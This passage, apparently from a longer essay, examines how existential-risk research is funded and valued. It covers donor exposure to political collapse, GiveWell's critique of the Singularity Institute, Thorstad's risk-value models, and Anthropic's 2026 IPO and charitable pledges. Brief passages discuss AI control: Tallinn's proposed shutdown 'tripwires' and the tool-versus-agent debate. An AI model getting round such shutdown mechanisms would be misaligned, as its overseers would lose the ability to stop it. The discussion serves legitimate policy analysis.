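A foreign branch may not be enough to keep research going. It protects staff and records, but not an income that depends on American shares. Even Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute got most of its recorded grant money from one American fortune.

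*Destabilization of the United States* (2024), expanded from a 2022 essay for an Open Philanthropy competition, focuses on those shares. Most of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth was then a stake of roughly 2% in Facebook's parent company, now called Meta. An authoritarian government could shut Facebook down or destroy most of its share value, which would wipe out billions of dollars intended for charity. The United States also has the largest AI safety and biosecurity efforts, so the same crisis could cut the field's income and disrupt its main centres.

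Politics does affect donors' fortunes, but so do more ordinary threats. The 2022 version of the essay also relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's money, which was gone within months, and Meta's shares crashed that year without a political collapse in the United States. Diversifying the investments would protect against market losses, and against political ones too if some of the assets were abroad.

Estimates of the chance of a breakdown differ greatly, partly because they describe different events. The essay cites research by a CIA-sponsored task force, which found that countries with partly democratic, partly authoritarian governments and politics split along ethnic lines had about a 4% chance a year of falling into civil conflict. At that rate, the chance over ten years would be about 34%. The essay leaves open whether the figure applies to the United States, which one index had moved into the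 partly democratic group while others still counted it as a democracy. Partly democratic countries may also be more prone to conflict mainly because their governments tend to be weak, and the American government is not weak. The essay also reports that Mike Berkowitz, who runs a network of donors concerned with democracy, said in 2022 that American democracy had a 50% chance of failing within six years. A democracy can fail without a civil war, and research charities might keep operating under the government that followed.

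Democratic backsliding would probably reduce the influence of existential-risk research. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* predicts that nearly all of the effective altruism movement's advocacy would become much harder. Much existential-risk research reduces danger only if officials act on it, so a biosecurity institute that kept its staff and donors could still lose most of its value if the health department stopped responding to it.

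A collapse might also delay AI by far more than four weeks, since many of the leading AI companies are American. But this would be a dangerous way to gain time. Armed groups or a new government could seize the companies' computers and models, and an authoritarian government might develop AI quickly to watch and control its own population. The lead in AI might pass to a country that took fewer precautions. Rival powers might also use the chance to settle old disputes by force.

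Nuclear weapons would be the most immediate problem, because the United States has several thousand of them and a divided army might not agree on who should guard them. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its strategic nuclear weapons were spread over four new countries, and the last of them did not reach Russia until 1996. In 1994 American specialists flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly secured factory in Kazakhstan. The financier George Soros gave emergency grants of $500 each to more than 20,000 former Soviet scientists, many of whom had almost no income.

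No nuclear war followed the Soviet collapse, which supports a reader's reply to O'Keefe. The reader wrote that empires have fallen before, and that even a severe American collapse would probably take decades, while other countries took over much of what the United States had done. O'Keefe agreed, but he worried more about a fast collapse like the Soviet one than a slow decline like that of Spain or France. He thought that securing nuclear weapons against unrest at home was fairly practical and possibly neglected. The Soviet case may also be too hopeful a guide, since the United States paid for much of the clean-up and could hardly do the same after its own collapse.

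To estimate the effect using Ord's method, suppose a collapse would double the risk of existential catastrophe this century from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. A 0.5% chance of collapse would then add about 0.08 percentage points to the total risk, and a 10% chance would add about 1.7 points, as much as Ord attributes to great-power war. Most of either increase would probably come from insecure weapons and conflict between major powers, and a small part from lost research budgets.

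## How much the research is worth

Losing existential-risk research makes the world more dangerous only if the research was reducing the risk. The research may have no effect, or may even raise the risk. Some philosophers and economists also argue that lowering the risk is worth much less than the field's supporters claim.

### GiveWell's criticism of the Singularity Institute

GiveWell made the most thorough early attempt to judge one of the field's organisations, the Singularity Institute. People kept asking GiveWell about the institute, so its co-founder Holden Karnofsky replied briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks that deserved serious discussion, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

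Readers replied with an argument about small probabilities. Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, compared a donation to a vote. In some American states one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting can be reasonable because the result affects so many people. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of doing that is worth seven lives.

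Karnofsky answered that he would act on a small probability if he trusted the estimate. For example, he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no estimate he trusted for the institute, only a story about a huge benefit. He called this *Pascal's Mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that paying seems worthwhile however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it.

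In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn tried to persuade Karnofsky that researchers should develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that nobody could yet say exactly what such tools were worth, and Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was his objection.

In a long critique on LessWrong in 2012, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had designed an AI far more intelligent than people, written a proof that its goals were safe, and had 100 leading experts check the proof. He thought switching the AI on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because a small error could be fatal and nobody would have tested the theory first.

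Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a *tool*. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an *agent* carries out its own plan. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and he expected advanced AI to do the same unless someone chose otherwise. A tool might also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

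Karnofsky's last main objection was that the work was premature. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that the research would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction. If it did have an effect, he expected it to raise the risk, because the institute was encouraging people to build agents.

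Karnofsky had doubts about the organisation too. It had few endorsements from relevant experts, set itself no measurable tests, and had lost more than a fifth of a year's budget in the 2009 theft. It also spent much of its time on activities far from its stated goal. According to GiveWell's interview notes, its president was working in 2011 on a plan for expert panels to review the evidence on subjects such as nutrition. Karnofsky thought that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating. He still considered catastrophic risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it save their money in a dedicated fund until better organisations appeared.

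### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and largely accepted its criticism of the institute's management. In the discussion under it, he said that he had phoned the institute's advisers when he took over, and most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The institute had since consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people checking them. One participant said the institute could not have made the reforms without more money than it had in earlier years, but others pointed out that several had cost almost nothing.

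The institute conceded much less on the technical argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a system that only gives advice can be dangerous too, and that designing a safe one takes the same specialists. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, competition might lead a seventh to build an agent, because agents are more powerful. A systems administrator in the LessWrong discussion had turned tools into agents on a small scale. Whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act on the answer to save himself the trouble. AI companies now sell agents, so the institute was right to expect people to build them.

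Muehlhauser also said the institute was not relying on one design, but wanted a team of experts who could judge which work would still matter as AI changed. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened some of his objections, but said a broader mission needed stronger evidence that the institute could carry it out.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was one of the field's main advocates, and he explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they knew of strong objections to its ideas. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious.

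He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to him much the same as the institute's, though clearer. Instead, the book attracted a good deal of praise, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. None of the critics he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong objections he had assumed did not exist.

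Technical progress also changed his view. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, made agents look easier to build than he had thought. Modern systems were harder to inspect than Google Maps.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) adds that studying the history of philanthropy made him less insistent on measurable feedback. He found many cases in which someone seemed to have done great good mainly by thinking carefully. He was not certain he was right to change his mind.

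Karnofsky had become convinced that the problem was real and that no other profession was dealing with it, but that was not evidence that the institute's research had lowered the risk. Open Philanthropy still expressed strong reservations about the technical research when it first gave the institute money in 2016. Karnofsky's original question, how anyone could tell whether such work was helping, went largely unanswered.

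A book from a largely privately funded institute helped change the mind of the man who became co-head of the field's largest funder, and he gave the reasons himself. This is one of the best-documented effects of the early research. But it was an effect on the field's income, and it doesn't show that the research reduced the danger.

### Effects on policy and practice

Nuclear security offers a stronger case. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, paid for a Harvard study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. In November 1991, just after congressional leaders had dropped an earlier aid plan, co-author Ashton Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within days, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the government spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling the weapons.

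Several people involved have said the study helped persuade other senators. They are not neutral, but the timing supports their account. The programme that followed paid for much of the clean-up after the Soviet collapse. The modest grant probably reduced a serious danger, although Nunn already wanted to act and might have succeeded later without it.

More recent claims of influence often rest on the fact that a government did what researchers had recommended. Shulman and Thornley give several examples in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, recommended that the Biden administration extend the New START arms treaty with Russia and join the other main nuclear powers in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war. The administration did both. But Joe Biden had already promised the extension while campaigning, and Russia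 wanted it too. The declaration repeated a line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The charity probably had little influence on either decision.

The evidence is slightly better for biosecurity. The same administration's 2023 budget included many proposals from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an expert panel that Open Philanthropy had helped fund. The proposals were specific, such as developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, so coincidence is less likely. But Covid-19 had given officials an obvious reason to want such vaccines, and Congress never provided most of the $88 billion the administration requested.

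For AI, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in safety grants from the National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that, which makes its role unusually easy to establish. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous AI abilities, and thanked the charity now called METR for its help. This acknowledgement is good evidence that outside researchers affected the company's practice, but weaker evidence that they lowered the risk, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time.

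These cases are strong evidence that the research sometimes has an effect. We can learn much less from them about the average grant, because nobody keeps a comparable list of reports that officials ignored.

### Research that may add to the danger

Some research meant to prevent a catastrophe could help cause one. David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* gives the example of asteroid deflection. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and mining companies or armed forces might want the technology for their own purposes. Toby Ord and others who take existential risk seriously have opposed developing it for this reason. But NASA tested a simple form of deflection in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

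Biology has a similar problem. In 2011 two laboratories with US government funding announced that they had modified the H5N1 bird-flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that a leak, or someone repeating the experiment, could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

The main criticism of AI-safety research is that it speeds up AI development. Researchers motivated by safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. The method made chatbots much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A more useful product attracts customers and investment, which pay for more powerful systems. Safety researchers may then have less time to work before those systems become dangerous.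 If a method brings the danger forward by a year, it has to contribute more to safety than the year of research they lose.

Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work, gave the best reply in 2023. He argued that the speed-up was small, because simpler methods worked nearly as well and companies would soon have used other means to make their chatbots useful. He also argued that researchers needed to solve the basic problem before they could study harder ones, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. If he is right, holding back the method would have delayed safety research along with the products. His argument is plausible, but he was defending his own work, and nobody can know how the years before ChatGPT would have gone without the method.

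Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and now defends safety work inside a company that builds the most powerful systems. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that such a company can develop cheap safety measures for competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Karnofsky thinks Anthropic is successfully walking a "thin line" between racing to win and putting safety first, though Karnofsky has an interest in believing this because he works there.

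The criticism that existential-risk research speeds up AI applies most strongly to research that makes commercial systems more useful. It hardly applies to work on laboratory accidents, arms control or independent tests of AI systems.

### What one safer century is worth

Even research that works may be less valuable than its supporters think. Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord in which every century of human history has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next one as well, and so on. Adding up all future centuries gives

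V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 0.2, the whole future is worth only 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries like the present one. If r is 0.1, it is worth 9, and if r is 0.001, it is worth 999.

Suppose each century is worth v, the risk is 20% a century, and research halves it for this century only. If humanity survives this century, it gets v plus a future worth 4v, or 5v in total. The research raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 0.5v. If the risk were 2% a century, survival would be worth 50v, but halving the risk would raise the chance of survival by only one point, so the research would still be worth 0.5v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the risk is, so even removing it completely is worth only one century.

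Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so comparing equal cuts in percentage points might seem fairer. On that comparison, high risk reduces the value of the research even more. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. This is because people who survive this century face the same risk in the next, so the higher the risk, the less extra time they can expect.

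Many supporters of the field believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In this model, each belief counts against the other.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore a very high value. Later centuries could be better or more populous than this one. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. With a risk of 0.2%, those figures rise to 50v and 49,950v, so growth helps most when the risk is already low. Research could also lower the risk in every future century, but if each century has the same value, a permanent 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only five-ninths of a century.

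The value of reducing risk can be very large without being astronomical. Eight billion people live a total of about 800 billion years in a century. Thorstad's example of a tiny effect, a cut of one trillionth in this century's risk, would be worth about ten months of one person's life. The best global health charities save a child for very roughly $5,000, or about $100 per year of life. At that price, the roughly $630 million of recorded philanthropy for AI and biological risk in 2025 would have bought 6.3 million years of life. To match that, the research would need to cut this century's risk by about 1 part in 127,000, for example from 20% to 19.9998%.

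This comparison somewhat favours the research because it treats the whole century as lost to extinction, even though extinction might not happen until 2090. Still, even in Thorstad's model, the research needs only a very small effect to compete with excellent charities. However, as Karnofsky found in 2010, nobody can measure an effect that small or rule out a harmful effect of the same size.

### A temporary danger

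Reducing existential risk could have astronomical value if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period of high risk the *time of perils*. A civilisation that survived it could expect a very long future, so surviving this century would be worth far more than if the risk stayed high.

The table shows what a one-off 10% cut in existential risk is worth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period. The values are in centuries like the present one.

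| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Making one century safer greatly improves humanity's chance of reaching a safe period only if the danger is short as well as temporary. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, making one of them safer makes almost no difference to whether humanity reaches the safe period.

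Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a sharp fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so quickly. Countries might unite, so that a government that now represents 5% of the world's people would represent all of them, but this would make survival at most 20 times as important to it. Thorstad thinks that could not reduce the risk nearly enough. He is also unconvinced that growing wealth would end the danger.

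Some people expect a powerful and well-designed AI to protect humanity from every other danger, which would end the time of perils quickly. Thorstad leaves out this important argument, which Muehlhauser used in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky as a reason to put AI ahead of other risks. Most of the field's philanthropy goes to AI, so many donors may be relying on this argument. Thorstad's model is therefore a better challenge to claims about asteroids or pandemics than to the case for AI safety. But the assumption that AI could end all other risks is speculative, and donors who rely on it should say so.

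### Whether populations recover

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question whether extinction is as different from other disasters as the field assumes. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because extinction would also prevent every later generation. That reasoning assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild the population.

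Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost to a disaster by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, the ratio is 100/100, or 1. If a disaster kills a quarter of humanity and the population recovers fairly soon, the loss over a very long future might be 0.25%, which makes the ratio 0.25/25, or 0.01. If the population stays a quarter smaller forever, the ratio is 25/25, the same as for extinction. A higher ratio means long-term donors get more from each dollar they spend on preventing that disaster.

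Whether the population recovers from a disaster depends on why people have children. In Thomas Malthus's theory, land limits the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and can feed more children, so numbers recover. If social norms determine family size instead, a couple who want two children will still want two after a pandemic, and the loss is permanent.

The third theory, which Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed in the 1980s, treats children as an economic choice. When there are fewer workers, wages rise, so parents can afford more children, but the time they spend raising them also costs more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the long-run fall in population can be proportionally larger than the original loss. If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, as a large nuclear war might come close to doing, wages and wealth per person stay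 the same, so the survivors have no economic reason to have more children.

Programmes that both save lives and build up capital could therefore do as much for the distant future as preventing extinction. Even if Malthus was right, a programme that permanently increased natural resources could support a larger population for ever.

These results depend on the assumption that people's reasons for having children will stay much the same for a very long time, which is doubtful. Alexandrie and Eden also assume that governments already divide their money among risks in a way that makes sense for people alive today. If governments neglect extinction more than other disasters, money spent on preventing it may still do more good than money spent on the others.

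Their argument makes preventing smaller catastrophes, and some ordinary development work, look better relative to preventing extinction, without reducing the value of preventing extinction itself. Karnofsky took a similar position in January 2014, when he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that global catastrophic risks, rather than only existential ones, were the right thing to be interested in (Open Philanthropy, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, 2014).

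### The case for public spending

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these disputes by leaving future generations out of the calculation. They ask whether preventing global catastrophes would pass the same cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%. Spread evenly, that risk is about 1.85% a decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

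Next they list measures that the United States could take. These include vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new viruses, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 of every 9 people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
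2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest standard rate, reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package is therefore worth buying even if only their benefits count, and neither Thorstad's model nor the population theories affect this result.

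The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the package would cost more than it is worth to living Americans if the true cut were below about 0.08 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would leave plenty of room for error if it were roughly right.

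The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it does not require forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Reducing that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. This is the best evidence that some catastrophe research is worth its cost, and it does not depend on any view about human extinction.

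### What governments would leave to donors

If governments followed Shulman and Thornley's advice, they would pay for much of what donors support now, including early detection of new diseases and technical research on AI safety. The package allows up to $10 billion for AI over the decade, or $1 billion a year, which is less than the $1.85 billion or so that philanthropists expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The biggest increase would be in biosecurity, where measures of this kind cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Actual government budgets are much smaller than the advice calls for.

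The cost-benefit test gives little support to work that mainly helps later generations. A catastrophe that killed all 9 billion people would count as only 1.8 times as bad as one that killed 5 billion, because the test doesn't count the people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley's main example of what they call "pure longtermist goods" is refuges, which could help a few survivors rebuild civilisation but would benefit hardly anyone alive today. They think governments should fund these goods when citizens are willing to pay for them, and that supporters should try to persuade more citizens. Until they succeed, research on refuges and on recovery from collapse will probably need donors.

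Early research on distant dangers would also struggle to pass a cost-benefit test. At a discount rate of 7%, a life saved in 50 years counts for about a thirtieth of a life saved now. By about 2005 the Singularity Institute was concentrating on a danger that most experts thought was decades away, if it was real at all. A finance ministry that applied the test correctly could easily have refused to fund the institute's work.

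## When the donors' wealth comes from artificial intelligence

The private donors who paid for that early work had mostly made their money from online payments, social media and internet calls. The next large fortunes may come from AI companies, so the field's income could rise and fall with the industry whose risks it studies. Two of the field's biggest donors already have a stake in that industry. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL. askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn as another early investor.

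### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each. Most were new shares, but WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company's seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks running the sale later bought extra shares, which raised the IPO's total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion.

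Nearly all of that money goes to Anthropic's business. Any money for charity would come from other shares, which the company, its founders and its employees have promised to give away. The value of those promises depends on the share price, which has been erratic. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. At that price, The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the company at $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.75 trillion *fully diluted*, which also counts shares that employees and others may receive later. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $122.18 on 3 December. The shares closed that day at $121.04.

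### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

On 18 October Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the plan needed stockholders' approval. They say Anthropic would wholly own the fund as a company, so it would not be an independent foundation. If Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares.

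That baseline is the IPO price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. The board could therefore add shares once the price passes about $124.50, less than 3% above the close on 3 December. The extra shares would be worth roughly $42 billion at that price.

The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press values the promised shares at $112 billion at the IPO price, which implies that the founders own about $140 billion of shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Reuters calculated from the prospectus that they own nearly $150 billion, which would make the promise worth almost $120 billion. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the promise was worth about $38 billion.

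About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charities of their choice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company gives three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. It says in its prospectus that it has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that the employees' own pledges are worth about $23 billion, or around 240 million shares at the price it used.

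| Promise | Shares, roughly | At the IPO price, $83 | At the low of 25 November, $73.85 | At the close on 3 December, $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 850m | $71bn | $63bn | $103bn |
| Founders' pledges | 1,350m | $112bn | $100bn | $163bn |
| Employees' pledges | 240m | $20bn | $18bn | $29bn |
| Company's matching shares | 550m | $46bn | $41bn | $67bn |
| Total | 2,990m | about $250bn | about $220bn | about $360bn |

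The total could count some shares twice if founders also take part in the matching programme. It equals about 17% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares and 23% of the shares outstanding after the first day. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20%, so the totals in the table are plausible but approximate. TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion leaves out the founders' pledges.

The recipients will have to wait for most of this money. Many employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Others could sell some shares from the first day of trading and can sell more after the company reports its earnings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Analysts at the data company PitchBook expect 2027 to be the weakest year in their forecast for the share price, as these releases add to the supply of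 shares. Employees who plan to sell and then donate may therefore have less to give than the December price suggests.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a small news site, values the stake at roughly $220 billion, based on the price investors paid in March 2026. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so there is no daily share price to check that value against.

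When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and what it called AI resilience, with no firm deadline. Manifund estimates the foundation's AI-safety giving in 2026 at $250 million. That is 1% of the commitment and about 0.1% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, but it is enough to make the foundation one of the field's largest funders.

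The foundation already owns its shares, so its wealth does not depend on a founder keeping a promise. The Anthropic founders have made voluntary pledges that they can withdraw, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. The foundation still has to turn its shares into cash before it can make large grants.

### How much has reached researchers

Very little of this wealth is cash yet. The founders' sales came to about $2 billion at the IPO price, or 1.4% of their holdings. Even donated shares may not reach a charity for years. Some employees use *donor-advised funds*, accounts that let donors give away shares, claim the tax deduction immediately, and recommend grants later. American law sets no deadline for those grants.

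Anthropic's announced grants are much smaller than the promises, and none is for existential-risk research. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. Anthropic also gave the city of San Francisco $50 million from outside the fund. In June it promised at least 400 non-profits $10,000 each, Anthropic-paid staff, and free use of Claude.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much of this money will eventually go to existential risk. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that AI-safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism will get a good deal of it. But the company employs about 5,300 people, and only a little over 60 current and former employees have publicly pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, a charity connected to effective altruism. At least one founder plans to give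 to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, that would match the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expected to commit to the subject in 2026.

### Spending it well

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thinks the sense of danger around AI should make donors enriched by it act faster. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, doubts the money will move quickly, because good uses for it are hard to find.

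The main limit on existential-risk research is people. Suppose one researcher costs $300,000 a year, including management and computing. An extra $1 billion a year would pay for about 3,300 researchers, which might double a field of a few thousand people. But experienced researchers take years to train, and some of them have to manage the newcomers. A funder that insisted on spending the money within a year would probably have to accept much weaker projects or pay existing staff more.

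A fund can spend money faster on equipment. It could buy protective masks for a pandemic, monitor waste water for new viruses or rent computers for AI experiments without first doubling the number of specialists. But buying equipment also takes preparation. The cash charity GiveDirectly spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for mobile phones that cost about $15 each, because its recipients need phones to receive money.

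Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pandemics, argued in December 2025 that donors should consider giving before the Anthropic money arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* summarises his reasoning: if the charities a donor supports will soon be much richer, the donor's money is worth more to them now. He said he would probably follow this advice himself, though a project like his could benefit from earlier donations.

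Suppose a dollar given today does 10 units of good. If the windfall arrives next year, other donors will fund the best projects and a further dollar will do only 4 units. If AI shares crash instead, many projects will lose funding and a dollar will do 12. A donor who expects the windfall with 80% probability should give now, because a dollar given next year would do 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 units on average. With these numbers, giving now is better whenever the chance of the windfall is above 25%.

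Giving early works only if the charity spends the money before the windfall instead of banking it. Hiring permanent staff on the expectation of a later grant would also be risky, as some organisations learned when FTX failed. Early money is most useful for work that is ready to start, or for managers who can help the charity grow.

### AI shares as a hedge

There is a financial argument for donors worried about AI to own shares in AI companies. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed a general version in a 2017 working paper, *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, which considers how a foundation should invest if it opposes what certain companies do. If a company's shares rise when it does more harm, owning them gives the foundation more money when it most needs it. An environmental foundation that owned oil shares, for example, would have more to spend on climate work after an oil boom.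 This strategy is often called *mission hedging*.

For AI, the argument is that rapid progress would make AI companies more valuable and safety research more urgent, so a donor with AI shares could pay for more research. If progress stalled, the shares would fall, but there would be less danger.

Suppose a donor has $100 million, which will still be worth $100 million in five years if held in cash. If held in AI shares, it is equally likely to become $160 million or $40 million, so the average is the same. Research progress grows with the square root of spending, so each additional dollar buys less. Progress is three times as valuable in one of the two outcomes as in the other. The table gives the average value of the research.

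| Donor holds | Research matters most when shares rise | Research matters most when shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Cash | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Shares are about 11% better than cash if danger and share prices rise together, but 21% worse if they move in opposite directions. Shares are therefore the better choice only if there is at least a 66% chance that danger and prices rise together. If the field could spend extra money without diminishing returns, shares would be 30% better in the first case and 30% worse in the second.

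This hedge works poorly for Anthropic's employees because they own shares in only one company. AI could advance quickly while Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI or to cheaper models that anyone can download. Shares in many AI companies would follow the industry's progress more closely. Donors also have to be able to sell their shares before the danger arrives, and many employees cannot sell until spring.

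Employees may also be slow to diversify once they can. In February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. Many staff seem to have thought the company was worth more than investors were paying. Its value roughly quadrupled by November, but keeping their shares leaves their future gifts exposed to a fall in the price.

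### A slowdown or a crash

The hedge would fail if governments or companies slowed AI development to make it safer. Researchers would have more time to work, but their donors would probably have less money. In the earlier example of ten researchers, a four-year delay raised the time available from 20 years to 24. If falling share prices cut the number of researchers to five, they would put in 120 researcher-years, compared with 200 from all ten without the delay. A donor who wants a slowdown and expects to fund research during it should hold a good deal of money outside AI.

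A long slowdown could hurt Anthropic's shares badly. On 24 November the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, a price that makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of that computing, which would leave less for shareholders.

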